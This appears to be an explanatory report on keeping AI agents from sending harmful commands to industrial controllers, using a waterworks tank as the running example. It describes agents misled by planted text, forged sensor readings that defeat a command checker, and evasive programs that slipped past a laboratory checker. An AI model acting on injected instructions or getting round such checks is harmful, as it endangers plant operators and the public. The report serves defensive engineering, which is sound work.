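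- sign OT communications broadly, and encrypt only what is sensitive, such as passwords and key exchanges
- begin with remote access, traffic that crosses network boundaries, and uploads of firmware or control programs
- tighten enforcement in phases as they gain confidence.

CISA's guidance recommends that makers include secure communication by default, publish their test data, and provide clearer upgrade paths for old equipment. It also recommends products that let owners replace the cryptography later, because quantum computers may break today's public-key methods within the working life of equipment now on sale. GovWin IQ's *Contractor Implications of CISA's OT Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026) says the guidance strongly signals that federal buyers will look unfavourably on licence fees for security. The advice is voluntary for now. Greig's *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory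 federal OT rules* (2026) reports that an industry coalition asked the agency in October to make baseline rules binding, but the proposal covers only equipment owned by federal agencies.

The phased approach has its own drawback. In the opening phase, as GovWin IQ describes it, devices sign messages but don't drop any that fail the check. A controller in that phase still carries out a forged command, and the owner gets at best a log entry. A log entry would have helped at Maroochy, but it wouldn't have blocked the commands. *Secure by Demand* makes a similar compromise over expired certificates, which should "fail loudly" while critical processes continue. That compromise seems more reasonable, because the holder of an expired certificate still has to prove they have the right key. The danger with the phased approach is that owners will stay in the opening phase indefinitely, and the unused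 signature check at the Polish farms suggests that many would.

Even the first step is impossible on some equipment. Richard Groome of the security firm e2e-assure, quoted in Industrial News' *CISA flags OT comms barriers for operators* (2026), says hardware limits, vendors' restrictions or safety certification can rule out a retrofit, and recommends closer monitoring instead. His firm sells monitoring, but the objection is sound, and CISA made much the same point in *Secure by Demand*. WaterISAC, the water industry's security information centre, expects owners to be coping with the old protocols "for decades" (*CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators*, 2026).

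### Old controllers behind a gateway

The usual solution for such equipment is wrapping, in which the owner puts a gateway, a small secure computer, in front of the old controller and leaves the controller and its protocol unchanged. The MCP server or supervisory system opens an authenticated connection to the gateway, which checks the sender's certificate, unwraps the ordinary Modbus message and passes it on. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four other departments and agencies, calls this the "next best solution" where a plant can't use a protocol's secure version.

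Between the gateway and the controller, the message is plain Modbus again, and the controller still obeys any sender. *Modbus Serial Link Communication Security Protocol Reference Specification and implementation guide* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) notes that Modbus over serial cable has no standard security and that a cable may run for more than a kilometre with several devices attached. It proposes a draft security standard. Until something like it is in use, anyone who connects to the cable can command every controller on it.

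How much a gateway protects therefore depends on where the owner puts it. If it sits in the same locked cabinet as the tank's controller, connected by a short cable with no other route in, an outsider would need to open the cabinet to bypass it. A single gateway at the edge of the site serving 40 controllers does not stop commands sent to them by a device already inside. At the smaller Polish heat plant, the attackers' commands would not have passed through a gateway at the site's edge.

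Wrapping can also be a step towards replacement. *Secure by Demand* suggests that when one device in a group fails, the owner replaces it with one that has a built-in gateway, which uses the old protocol with its neighbours and the secure one with everything else. Each purchase then shrinks the unprotected part of the network, and the owner avoids replacing everything at once.

### A valid signature on a bad command

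Of the three ways to flood the waterworks, authentication works best against an outsider sending commands directly, because the equipment refuses commands from anyone without a key. Goodman (2026), in *Securing Operations vs. Operators*, a post for the security vendor BlackBerry, says authenticated communication could have prevented attacks such as Industroyer, the malware that cut power in Kyiv in 2016. That is plausible if the attackers did not also control a computer that would have held the keys. In the Ukrainian attack a year earlier, they probably did. Authentication must also cover changes to controllers' programs and settings, the main method in the American attacks of 2026.

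Authentication does not stop an agent that has made a mistake or that an outsider has misled. Researchers have repeatedly misled agents in tests. If a mistaken or misled agent requests 95 percent, the MCP server computes a valid code for that value and the controller accepts it.

Defenders of authentication reply that an owner can limit an agent only if the system can identify it. *Secure by Demand* warns that many OT devices have a single administrator account, which people share, so nobody can tell who made a given change. The warning is about people, but it also applies to an agent that uses an operator's credentials. With its own certificate, the agent can have a role that lets it write the tank's target but not stop the pumps or change an alarm. If it misbehaves, the owner can revoke that certificate without affecting the operators' access. CISA's zero trust guide also recommends granting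 powerful access only when someone needs it and for a limited time, as operators already do for outside technicians. An agent could get an hour's permission to adjust the tank before an inspection.

This reply is persuasive, but such an arrangement is harder to build than it sounds. DNP3's designers found this when they tried to have field devices authenticate individual people. *Authentication of individual users in DNP3 Secure Authentication* (2019) explains why it failed. The control station had to hold every user's key, so it could impersonate any of them, and the field device was authenticating only the station. The standard's committee declared the feature obsolete and decided to remove it from the next version. An MCP server that holds the keys for several agents is in the same position as that control station. If the agents share a certificate with each other or with the supervisory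 software, the controller can't determine which of them sent a command. Even with separate certificates, the controller can identify only the agent, not the person who instructed it.

Separate identities also add to the certificate work that operators already dislike. A contributor to *MODBUS/TCP Security (over TLS)*, a discussion on an industrial software forum, complains that each connection needs its own certificate from an authority the controller trusts, because secure Modbus puts the role in the certificate. A plant also can't simply reuse an agent's office login. CISA's zero trust guide tells owners not to connect business and OT identity systems directly, since an intruder in one could then reach the other. Staff at the waterworks would have to issue the agent a second identity for the plant and withdraw it when it is no longer needed.

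For the most dangerous changes, an owner can require a person to act at the equipment itself. According to *Secure by Demand*, an engineer who changes the logic of a freight railway's signals commonly needs a password and a one-time code, and also has to press a button on the controller beside the track. A misled agent could not press the button, even with a valid certificate. The same rule would be impractical for a tank whose target changes every day.

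If the tank overflowed, separate identities would at least help narrow the search for the cause. A command signed with the agent's key would make it less likely that the command came from an outsider who had only reached the network, although somebody might have stolen the key. The controller's log could not show whether the agent had followed planted text or made its own mistake, so the waterworks would also need a record of everything the agent had read.

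## The case for controlling the path to the controller

Controllers that cannot check who sent a command will stay in service for decades, so some engineers conclude that the protection has to be in the firewalls and gateways that a command must pass through to reach the controller.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and seven partner agencies argue in *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* (2026) that "the boundary becomes the primary defence against external threats" because many OT systems are hard to update or replace. Staff can patch or swap a firewall without stopping the process behind it, but they can seldom do the same with a controller. The agencies also tell owners to treat network barriers around obsolete equipment as temporary, set a timeline for replacing that equipment, and move to authenticated protocols, so they disagree with advocates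 of authentication mostly about what to do first.

### Zones and conduits

IEC 62443, a widely used series of industrial security standards, includes "restricted data flow" among its seven foundational requirements. To meet this requirement, an owner divides the plant into zones and conduits. Dragos' *Understanding ISA/IEC 62443* describes a zone as a group of systems with the same security requirements and a conduit as a group of communication channels between zones.

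The waterworks might put the tank's controller and the operator's screens in one zone, the historian in a second, and the office computers, including the one that runs the agent, in a third. A firewall on each conduit lists the permitted connections by network address and type of traffic, and drops everything else. An intruder on an office computer then can't send the controller a Modbus message, because no entry on the list allows it. In Lviv, where little separated the router from the heating controllers, such a list would at least have made the attack harder.

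A firewall between zones does not filter traffic within a zone. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, points out that an intruder who has entered a zone can still move from device to device. Owners can make the zones smaller, even to the point where a sensor may communicate only with its own controller, but someone has to keep the rules for every extra boundary correct.

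Owners also have to find the boundary before they can guard it. The boundary includes radio links, which the Maroochy attacker used to get in, and NCSC warns that an unsecured radio link inside a plant may be missing from the network diagram.

### A buffer between office and plant

Many plants put a small separate network, called a demilitarised zone (DMZ), between the office and the equipment. Computers on either side can exchange data with machines in the DMZ, but not directly with each other. NCSC recommends keeping a copy of the historian there, so that office software can query the copy without connecting to the plant.

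People who work on the equipment from elsewhere log in to a jump host, a hardened computer in the DMZ that is the only entrance for remote access. CISA strongly recommends one because it puts a login in front of equipment that has none. The firewall page at the Polish wind and solar farms was also a single entrance with a login, but it lacked the second factor that CISA wants on a jump host.

NCSC also wants every connection to start from inside the plant. The firewall can then refuse all attempts from outside, and someone scanning the internet finds nothing to attack. But an ordinary network connection carries data both ways once it is open, so a compromised machine in the DMZ could send harmful data back along it. NIST suggests making the rules for outgoing connections as strict as those for incoming ones.

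### One-way gateways

A one-way gateway, or data diode, physically removes the return channel. In a common design, an optical fibre has a light source at the plant's end and only a light sensor at the other. No password, setting or software fault can make such a link carry traffic inward. In NIST's example, a gateway between levels 2 and 3 can protect the controllers and operators' screens from an attack on the levels above.

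The drawback of a one-way gateway is that nobody outside the plant can request anything. A Modbus client reads a register by sending the controller a request, so even reading needs inward traffic. Instead, a program inside the plant has to collect the readings and send them out. It receives no acknowledgement, so it can't tell whether they arrived.

NCSC says a diode guarantees only the direction of traffic. It doesn't stop malware on a removable drive, which is probably how Stuxnet reached Natanz, or an intruder with another way in, such as the modem at the smaller Polish heat plant. An owner who later wants to send commands might add a second diode pointing inward, with software to coordinate the pair. NCSC considers that a bad design because the software on the plant side again has to process untrusted data.

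A diode is also useful during an attack, because the plant can cut its other connections and still send readings to people elsewhere.

### Filters that pass reads and block writes

If some traffic must go inward, the owner can install a protocol-aware filter, which examines the content of each message. An ordinary firewall rule permits or blocks all Modbus traffic between two computers, so it can't allow reading the tank's level while blocking changes to its target. In Modbus, the function code shows whether a request reads or writes, so a protocol-aware filter can pass reads and drop writes. CISA's zero trust guide describes finer permissions, set separately for each data point in a controller.

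At the waterworks, the Modbus filter belongs between the MCP server and the controller. The agent's tool call reaches the MCP server in MCP's own format, so a filter between the agent and the server would have no Modbus traffic to inspect. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of course notes, observes more generally that requests between programs don't fit traditional firewall rules.

Encryption makes filtering harder. If the Modbus message travels inside TLS, the filter must decrypt it to find the function code, and anyone who takes over the filter can then read or alter everything that passes through. Signing messages without encrypting them avoids this problem. *Zero Trust Outcomes Using ISA/IEC 62443 Standards* (2024), from ISAGCA, an industry alliance of the International Society of Automation, describes a TLS setting that leaves messages readable on links to field devices.

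### What the agencies want for AI systems

The December 2025 guidance on AI in OT applies the same ideas. CISA and its eight partners prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system, or an intermediary passes it on, without giving the system standing access to the plant. For data that must reach the business network, they recommend one-way transfer and "audited staging buffers", holding areas with a record of what passed through. They aim to keep the AI system from becoming "a persistent attack path into OT".

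If an AI system does need a new connection, the agencies want it approved and routed through the existing DMZ or jump host. They also want logs to record the AI under its own identity. One of their examples is a predictive maintenance system with read-only access to plant data.

NCSC's principles are stricter than the AI guidance on one point. Under the principles, monitoring, analytics and business systems should have no direct control over equipment, so an agent on the office network could recommend a target of 60 percent but not write it. The AI guidance allows for active control, with conditions about human approval. All eight agencies behind the NCSC principles also signed the AI guidance, so they presumably see no conflict.

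Both documents give advice and don't report measurements, and NCSC describes its principles as goals, not minimum requirements. Companies that sell firewalls, including Cisco, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks, contributed to the AI guidance. The case for a one-way gateway depends little on their judgement because it follows from how the hardware works. It is much less certain that owners will keep every other route closed, and the incidents of 2025 and 2026 are discouraging.

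### Where zero trust has to bend

John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, introduced zero trust in 2010 as a response to the weakness of network boundaries. Under zero trust, being on the right network gives a user or device no privileges. The system checks each access request based on who is asking, from which device, and what that person or program may do.

In their April 2026 guide, CISA and its partners write that applying office-style zero trust to all OT is "neither reasonable nor feasible". Many controllers can't take part in zero-trust checks. NIST therefore suggests applying zero trust to compatible equipment, typically at level 3 and above and in the DMZ. The waterworks would check identities strictly at the jump host and the MCP server, and rely on segmentation to protect the controller.

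Zero trust must also give way to safety. IEC 62443 says that security measures must not harm a plant's essential functions unless a risk assessment supports the exception. ISAGCA lists these functions as the safety functions, control of the process, and the operator's ability to view and manipulate the equipment. Suppose a pump at the waterworks is overheating and the operator orders it to stop, but the server that verifies logins has failed. Refusing the command would be correct in office software, but at the plant it could destroy the pump or injure somebody, so the stop command has to work without the login check.

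CISA calls emergency access "non-negotiable". Its guide suggests break-glass accounts, which bypass the usual checks for a limited time and under close audit. NCSC says any attempt to use one should set off the security team's most serious alarm. Cutting a connection can also cause disruption, because some equipment shuts down automatically when it loses its network. NIST advises owners to decide in advance how much disruption the equipment can tolerate.

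Attackers can also exploit each exception. If the controller obeyed a stop command from anyone, an outsider could cut the town's water pressure, which was one of the harms in the American attacks of July 2026. It seems safer to tie the exception to a place, such as a stop button beside the pump, than to a type of message. The agent does not need a break-glass account.

### The tank with no way in

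Suppose the waterworks installs a one-way gateway at the edge of the plant. A program inside reads the tank's level and target every few seconds and pushes them to the copy of the historian in the DMZ. The operator asks the agent to have the tank at 60 percent for tomorrow's inspection. The agent queries the copy, uses recent demand to estimate how long the level will take to fall, and recommends a time to change the target. The operator then enters 60 on the plant's own screen.

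An outsider who plants text in a maintenance note can now make the agent recommend 95 percent, but can't make it set 95 percent. Taking over the agent's computer wouldn't let the outsider change the setting either, because no cable from it leads inward. The tank overflows only if the operator follows the bad advice, and CISA and its partners warn that plausible but false output can lead operators into unsafe decisions. The operator would also need to see the time of each reading. Otherwise, if the program inside stopped, he might act on an hour-old level. The copied data needs protection too. The agencies note that attackers could use a central store of plant data to plan a more targeted attack.

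The waterworks gives up some of the agent's usefulness. If a valve sticks overnight, the agent can only wake someone. That is a small loss for a tank whose target changes perhaps once a day, but it would be much larger in the simulated factory, where the agents' job was to work around faults.

### The tank with one way in

NAMUR, a German standards group for process control in the chemical industry, has a design that gives outside applications read-only access to plant data. Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request* describes a further recommendation, NE 178, which adds a controlled route for sending requests back to the plant and requires them to pass a fixed sequence of checks.

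Pakala and Diedrich (2024), in *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept*, built a prototype for a single water tank. The outside application can make only two requests, to open the inlet valve or to close it. It doesn't need to know how the plant is laid out. The request then goes through these steps:

1. A first server authenticates the application, confirms that it may make this request, and turns the request into a precise instruction.
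2. A second server, which the application can never contact, matches the instruction to a variable in the plant.
3. The second server checks whether the plant is ready for the change and whether the change is acceptable now. It won't close the inlet if the water is already below the midpoint between the tank's limits.
4. If every check succeeds, the second server makes the change.

The servers log requests and replies with timestamps. NE 178 also specifies that an application that fails to authenticate gets no reply, so a failed attempt gives an outsider no information. The prototype demonstrates the sequence but does not test it against attackers.

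A simpler version at the waterworks would allow writes only from the MCP server to the register that holds the tank's target. The waterworks would then have to trust every part of that path.

| Part of the path | What the waterworks has to trust |
|---|---|
| Agent | That it requests the change the operator wanted, whatever else it has read |
| Token and keys | That nobody has copied them |
| MCP server | That it accepts calls only from the right agent and chooses the right register, and that no intruder controls it |
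| Filter | That its rule still matches the register after someone reprograms the controller, and that its own software is sound |
| Staff | That nobody widens the rule for a repair and forgets to narrow it again |
| Limits on the value | That something on the path rejects a dangerous target |

With the one-way gateway, none of these had to work to keep the agent from moving the valve.

### A permitted route through the boundary

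The main objection to this approach is that an agent with write access is itself a route through the boundary. The firewall and the filter pass its commands because the owner configured them to. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, calls the general problem "pivoting" in *Zero Trust Security for Electric Operating Technology* (2023). An attacker reaches one device through communication that the boundary allows, then attacks others from there. With an agent, the attacker may not need to take over any device, because a misleading document could be enough to misdirect the agent.

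Agents can also come in through routes the owner approved for people. A vendor's support agent might use the remote access path a technician once used, according to Zentera's *How to Secure AI Agent Access to Operational Technology*. Cyolo's *AI Agents in OT* (2026) adds that an AI tool on an engineer's laptop may be able to act within the engineer's logged-in session. Both companies have a commercial interest in the problem, but the second scenario is hard to dismiss because it could happen without anyone at the waterworks deciding to connect an agent, and the jump host would record a normal login by the engineer, including the second factor.

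Defenders of the approach reply that one narrow route is easier to inspect than many. The NCSC similarly advises that suppliers share one hardened entrance instead of each having their own. On the agent's route, one program writes to one register, perhaps once a day, so a second write that day or an attempt to access any other register is reason enough to call the operator. Staff can also close the route without stopping anything else.

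A narrow route limits how far the damage can spread. But sending everything through one gateway makes that gateway a more valuable target, because whoever controls it controls every route through it. Narrowing the route also doesn't prevent the overflow, because a filter that only separates reads from writes allows a setpoint of 95 percent as well as one of 60 percent.

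## The case for letting agents act through a program that checks each command

Researchers and builders who want agents to operate equipment would put a command checker between the agent and the controller. The checker is a program that contains no language model and uses written rules to accept or reject each command. The agent can send it requests but can't change its rules. To reject a target of 95 percent at the waterworks, the checker would need a rule for how full that particular tank may get.

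Proponents want agents in control because plants run into situations that nobody programmed for. Xia (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, argues that the combinations of plant states and tasks multiply too fast for engineers to write a rule for each. Writing a checker's rules is a smaller job because they only have to cover what the agent may not do. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for judging language models' advice to industrial operators, puts the idea this way: "the answer is not the unit of safety; the proposed action is". The agent can reason badly or follow text planted by an attacker, as long as the checker stops any harmful command that results.

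Telling the model to refuse dangerous requests is a poor substitute for checking each command with a program. In *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026), a small model, Mistral 7B, translated operators' requests into controller changes. In 132 of the requests, the operator asked for an out-of-range value, tried to bypass a protection, or claimed an approval without evidence. The model proposed an action for 123 of them, and still did so for 83 when instructed to refuse anything unsafe. A stronger model would probably do better, but nobody could say in advance which requests it would get wrong, whereas a program that rejects targets above 80 percent will reject every such target.

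### Seven checks on one request

The first step is to limit the agent to named actions, such as "set the tank's level target", rather than letting it write any number to any register. The checker supplies the register address. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026), the model similarly has to choose from a finite vocabulary of actions and never issues raw calls to sensitive tools. Named actions also make the later checks possible, because the checker can't apply a rule about tank levels unless it can identify a number as a tank level.

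The program next checks the command against a list of permitted objects. The waterworks might let the agent change this tank's target but not the chlorine dosing or the alarm limits. The program blocks commands to anything not on the list, so new equipment is protected by default.

The value must then fall within a range that suits the tank, say 40 to 80 percent, and not just within the range the register can hold.

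Rate limits restrict how often and how far a value may change. Without them, an agent could wear out the valve by alternating between 40 and 80 percent every few seconds, even though both values are within the permitted range. *APEXA* (2026), a system that lets an agent run X-ray experiments at a synchrotron, applies several such limits to motors. It checks the limit switches, the permitted positions, any move of more than half the motor's range, the speed, and the duration of manual movements. In 200 trials with a simulated motor controller and four language models, no forbidden command got past the checks.

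Preconditions compare the command with the current state of the plant. "Open inlet valve for filling" is harmless when the tank is 50 percent full and dangerous when it is 96 percent full. Taukoor and colleagues built 15 such pairs of cases from the rules of a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. They also proved that a model that sees only the text, however capable, gets exactly one case in each pair right on average. It must allow the command with the same probability *q* in both states, so it is right with probability *q* in the safe state and 1 − *q* in the unsafe one.

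Without the plant's state, none of the four models the researchers tested solved more than three of the 15 pairs, even when given the safety rules, and the few successes came from random variation between answers to identical prompts. With the state, the models solved 13, 11, 4 and 0 pairs. These were small models for late 2026, and nobody executed the commands. A fixed program that applied the rules solved all 15, but the researchers had used the same rules to define the right answers. The perfect score therefore confirms that the program had enough information, but doesn't show whether the rules are any good.

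The readings must come from the plant, not from the agent's message, and must still be true when the command arrives. Taukoor and colleagues warn that a correct decision can become wrong if something changes between the check and the execution.

For commands whose effects are harder to foresee, the checker can run the change in a simulation first. This is one use of a digital twin, a software model that tracks the state of the real equipment. At the waterworks, the simulation would start from the current water level and apply the new target and tonight's expected demand. The checker would reject the command if the simulated tank overflowed or ran dry. The result depends on both the demand forecast and the tank model, so a simulation based on expected demand is weak evidence of what would happen if a main burst.

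Finally, the checker reads back the result of each command. The controller's echo of a Modbus write confirms only that it stored the number, so the checker should look at the valve's position and the water level as well as the register. *PLCWorld* (2026), a benchmark for controller programs written by language models, gives a similar example of a gripper that must be holding a workpiece before the arm lifts it. Reading back the result comes too late to prevent the first mistake, but it can stop the agent from taking further steps that depend on it.

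A command has to pass every check. *ADMITBench* calls its gates "non-compensatory", meaning that a good result on one can't make up for failing another.

### A simple controller in reserve

All but the last of these checks happen before a command is sent. A related design, called Simplex, monitors the process while the agent's commands are running and takes control away from the agent if necessary. *GURU* (2026), which describes a system of agents for engineering and operations, traces Simplex to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. Engineers have since used it in flight control and spacecraft.

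Simplex combines a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify with a simple, verified one. A monitor switches from the complex controller to the simple one when the process approaches the edge of its safe region. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the purpose is to limit the complex controller's authority without having to prove that controller correct. A second copy of the agent would be a bad backup because copies share their design faults, which is the reason *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) gives for pairing different algorithms.

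At the waterworks, the agent would be the complex controller, and the simple controller would only close the inlet valve. The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while closing the valve can still keep the tank below its limit. If the valve takes 20 seconds to close, a level just under the limit may still go over it as water continues to flow in. Simplex therefore has to keep the system in the region from which the simple controller can still recover, which is smaller than the region where nothing has gone wrong yet.

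The design also suits technology that changes every few months. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) explains that the safety argument is meant to cover the gate, so the owner can replace the model behind it without repeating the argument. It adds that this can fail under a widely used way of certifying such gates when the gate observes only part of the state. A gate at a waterworks with one level sensor is in that position.

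*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) considers how to apply Simplex to language models an open question, because they fail through faulty reasoning and ignored procedures instead of broken hardware. This seems a minor problem for the tank, because the monitor reads the water level, which rises the same way whatever the reason for the command. The problem is more serious where no sensor measures the harm, for instance if an agent that plans maintenance keeps postponing a pump inspection.

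### Eighty seconds of water

Suppose the waterworks lets the agent request an inflow directly. The tank has a floor area of 10 m², and the water must not rise above 4.0 m. The agent requests 0.05 m³ per second. The checker decides every 60 seconds, and the valve takes another 20 seconds to close. To be safe, the checker assumes that customers draw no water and that the full flow continues until the valve has shut.

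In the worst case, water flows in for 80 seconds. At 0.05 m³/s, that adds 4 m³, which raises the level in a 10 m² tank by 0.4 m. If the water starts at 3.2 m, it could reach 3.6 m, so the request passes. If it starts at 3.7 m, it could reach 4.1 m, so the request fails. The request passes for starting levels up to 3.6 m.

The check works repeatedly because each approval ensures that, if the program refuses the next command, closing the valve will still keep the water below the limit.

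Engineers use a barrier function to write such a check for processes in general. The condition is:

dh/dt ≥ −α · h(x)

Here *x* is the state of the process, and *h(x)* is the safety margin, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. dh/dt is the rate at which the proposed command would change the margin. The engineer chooses α, a positive number in units of one per second. The margin may shrink no faster than α times its current value, so the permitted rate falls towards zero as the process nears the edge.

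For the tank, the state is the water level *L* and the margin is 4.0 − *L*. An inflow *q* into a tank of area *A* shrinks the margin at a rate of *q*/*A*, so dh/dt = −*q*/*A* and the condition becomes:

q ≤ α · A · (4.0 − L)

If the engineer sets α to 1/80 per second, this is the same check as before, because it requires 80 seconds of inflow to fit into the remaining space. A larger α could permit flows that the valve couldn't stop in time. The formula also gives the largest acceptable request, which at 3.7 m is (1/80) × 10 × 0.3 = 0.0375 m³ per second. The checker could return that value to the agent instead of just refusing the command.

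### When the level reading is wrong

This calculation depends on an accurate water level reading. If the sensor reads 3.2 m when the water is at 3.7 m, the checker calculates a worst case of 3.6 m and passes a request that could take the tank to 4.1 m. A sensor stuck at one value is worse, because the checker repeats the mistake every minute. The table shows an agent that keeps requesting the same inflow while nobody draws water.

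| Time | Level, working sensor | Checker's decision | True level, sensor stuck at 3.2 m | Checker's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 3.2 m | Pass (worst case 3.6 m) | 3.2 m | Pass (worst case 3.6 m) |
| 60 s | 3.5 m | Pass (worst case 3.9 m) | 3.5 m | Pass (worst case 3.6 m) |
| 120 s | 3.8 m | Refuse (worst case 4.2 m), valve closes | 3.8 m | Pass (worst case 3.6 m) |
| 180 s | At most 3.9 m | Refuse | 4.1 m | Pass (worst case 3.6 m) |

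With the stuck sensor, the water passes the limit after 160 seconds, and every decision has followed the rules correctly.

A fixed allowance covers small sensor errors. If the sensor is accurate to 5 cm, the checker adds 5 cm to each reading and stops approving the request at 3.55 m. The allowance doesn't cover a broken sensor or a forged reading, which may be wrong by any amount. A second sensor of a different type helps, as long as the two don't send their readings through the same compromised device. The checker can also compare the reading with the level expected from the flow. After a minute of inflow at 0.05 m³ per second with no outflow, the level must have risen by 0.3 m, so an unchanged reading is a reason to close the valve. In a real town, customers may be drawing water as fast as it comes in, and the checker would need a flow meter on the outlet to distinguish this from a false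 reading.

The reported false measurements in Lviv suggest that forged readings are a realistic danger. Someone who can forge readings at the waterworks doesn't have to defeat the checker, because the false readings will lead it to approve the commands that cause the overflow.

### Four prototypes from 2026

*IndustriConnect* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes MCP servers for ten industrial protocols and reports tests of three, including Modbus and OPC UA. The owner can disable all writes. The tests included reading values back after a write. All 480 ordinary runs succeeded, and all 210 runs with a deliberate fault returned a clear error message. Further runs tested heavy use and restarts, bringing the total to 870.

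Xavier and colleagues ran all their tests on one computer with simulated devices, using fixed sequences of tool calls instead of a language model. The results are evidence that the software does what its developers intended, but they don't show whether it can contain an agent. The software's range check for Modbus only rejects numbers too large for a register, so a target of 95 percent would pass. The prototype also has no permissions for individual users and no audit log. Its developers recommend adding both, along with human approval for safety-critical writes.

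Xia's digital-twin system has been used closer to real machinery, on a laboratory production line under human supervision. The twin gives the agents a description of the line's state and a list of services they may call. Each service is either a skill of a whole module, such as transporting a workpiece, or a single function, such as running a motor. In the first study, agents planned production for 50 tasks, and 88 percent of the plans ran successfully.

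A later study tested models on 100 situations from the line. GPT-4o chose the correct command in 81 percent of them, including all the routine cases but only 41 percent of the exceptions, such as missing parts and failed sensors. In one case, a conveyor had failed to move and the correct response was to alert a supervisor, but a model ordered the conveyor into reverse to clear a possible jam. Reversing the conveyor was on the list of permitted services. After further training on examples from the line, GPT-4o chose correctly every time.

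These experiments date from 2023 to 2025, so current models would probably score higher without the extra training. The weak result on exceptions is still a problem, because handling exceptions is the reason for using an agent. Xia leaves simulation tests and formal checks of the commands to future work. The twin currently restricts which requests the agents can make, but doesn't check whether a permitted request is sensible.

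The simulated factory with the wooden blocks applies preconditions earlier, before the model has chosen anything, by hiding tools that make no sense at the moment. Köhle and colleagues designed this filter to remove operations that the controllers would have rejected anyway, and it isn't a defence against harmful ones. It didn't prevent futile ones either. When every block in one assembly module was defective, the arrangement with a coordinating agent solved the task in only two of ten runs. In the others, it kept assembling and inspecting until time ran out.

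*Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that defends gateways, the small computers that connect household or industrial devices to a network. Language models propose a combination of actions, chosen only from a list of ten. A fixed program then checks that the actions don't conflict, come in the right order, and fit the gateway's computing and energy budget. All ten actions are network defences, such as blocking an address or separating part of the network, and none moves a machine. The researchers ran the system on ten real Raspberry Pi computers, but with replayed attack traffic.

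The fixed program refused 496 of 500 plans in one test and 995 of 1,000 in another. After each refusal, the gateway used a simple default defence. No forbidden combination ran, and Jamshidi and colleagues interpret the refusals as strict enforcement. But with 99 percent of its plans refused, the agent could do almost nothing, and the gateways would have been about as safe with the default defence alone. The paper gives reasons for only 22 of the 496 refusals, so it is hard to tell whether the plans were bad or the program was too strict.

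### A checker on laboratory hardware

The best evidence that a checker can be both strict and usable comes from a Duke University experiment that traps single charged atoms and molecules, where mistakes could damage the apparatus. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, let an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 write and run programs on the experiment.

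The agent can contact only the checker, which forwards a request only if it comes with a single-use token tied to the request's exact contents. To get a token, the agent must have its program run in a simulation on a separate computer. The checker compares every frequency, voltage and pulse with limits that the operator has set for each device, and blocks any program that exceeds one. If the program uses a device with no set limits, or the simulation is inconclusive, the checker blocks the program and refers it to a person. With this setup, the agent built a complete set of calibration procedures, with occasional advice from the operators.

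The researchers then tested the checker on a second apparatus, at the University of Maryland. It approved all 631 legitimate calibration programs and blocked every straightforward attempt to exceed a limit. They also tried deliberately evasive programs, and some passed, partly because the simulation doesn't reproduce every feature of the devices and partly because a screen for suspicious code can't recognise every way of writing the same operation. The designers assumed an agent that makes mistakes or reads misleading text, and they don't claim that the checker would stop a determined attacker.

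Checking an agent's commands would be easier at a waterworks in one respect. The laboratory's agent writes whole programs in a general-purpose language, while the tank's agent fills in one number, so there is much less for its checker to miss.

### Hazards that nobody listed

A checker enforces only the rules people write, and they won't think of everything. At the waterworks, a level target of 45 percent passes the range check but might leave too little water to fight a large fire. If nobody wrote a rule about fire reserves, the checker won't stop the agent from choosing that target.

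Supporters reply that the checker should list what is allowed and refuse the rest, as the one at Duke does with unknown devices. This works well for equipment and actions but less well for circumstances, since 45 percent is fine on most nights and the owner can't list every exception. Narrower ranges reduce the problem, but they also remove some of the flexibility the agent was meant to provide. Supporters also expect other protection behind the checker. Wang and colleagues kept the most hazardous equipment away from the agent, and Taukoor and colleagues want the controller to keep its own interlocks. Many plants also have an independent safety system.

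Someone also has to keep the rules up to date. At Duke, the checker stores a record of the programs it has approved, so an operator who tightens a limit must cancel the old approvals by hand. Plant staff who forget to narrow a firewall rule after a repair could easily forget this too.

### Safe steps in a bad order

Commands that are each harmless can cause damage together. Opening the inlet of one tank may be safe, but opening four at once could lower the pressure in the main that feeds them. The Duke checker can miss this kind of problem when several channels drive one laser beam. Each channel can stay within its own limit while the total is too high, unless the operator has written a limit for the total. The checker also checks only the operations in the current program, so it doesn't account for settings left by an earlier one.

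The tank calculation avoids one version of the problem because it starts from the measured level each time. An agent can't push the water past the limit by splitting one large request into ten small ones made one after another, because each new measurement includes the water that earlier requests let in. More generally, a rule about the state of the plant catches accumulated effects that a rule about single commands misses, provided somebody has identified the right quantity to measure.

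Rules can also cover sequences of commands. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes "shields", programs that enforce conditions over time, such as "never start the pump until the valve has opened". *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) checks whether a command is safe now and whether it leaves the rest of a trip possible, for example with enough of a limited budget remaining. The same check would suit a tank that has to be full by morning.

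But the work of checking a program grows quickly, because each measurement that can change what the program does next creates another branch. With 20 yes-or-no measurements, there are over a million possible paths. The Duke simulation follows only one path, and its designers limit automatic approval to programs whose operations don't depend on measurements. A plant could similarly let the agent change one thing at a time, pausing to read back the result before the next change. The delays would be a minor problem at a waterworks but a major one in a busy factory.

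### A way around the checker

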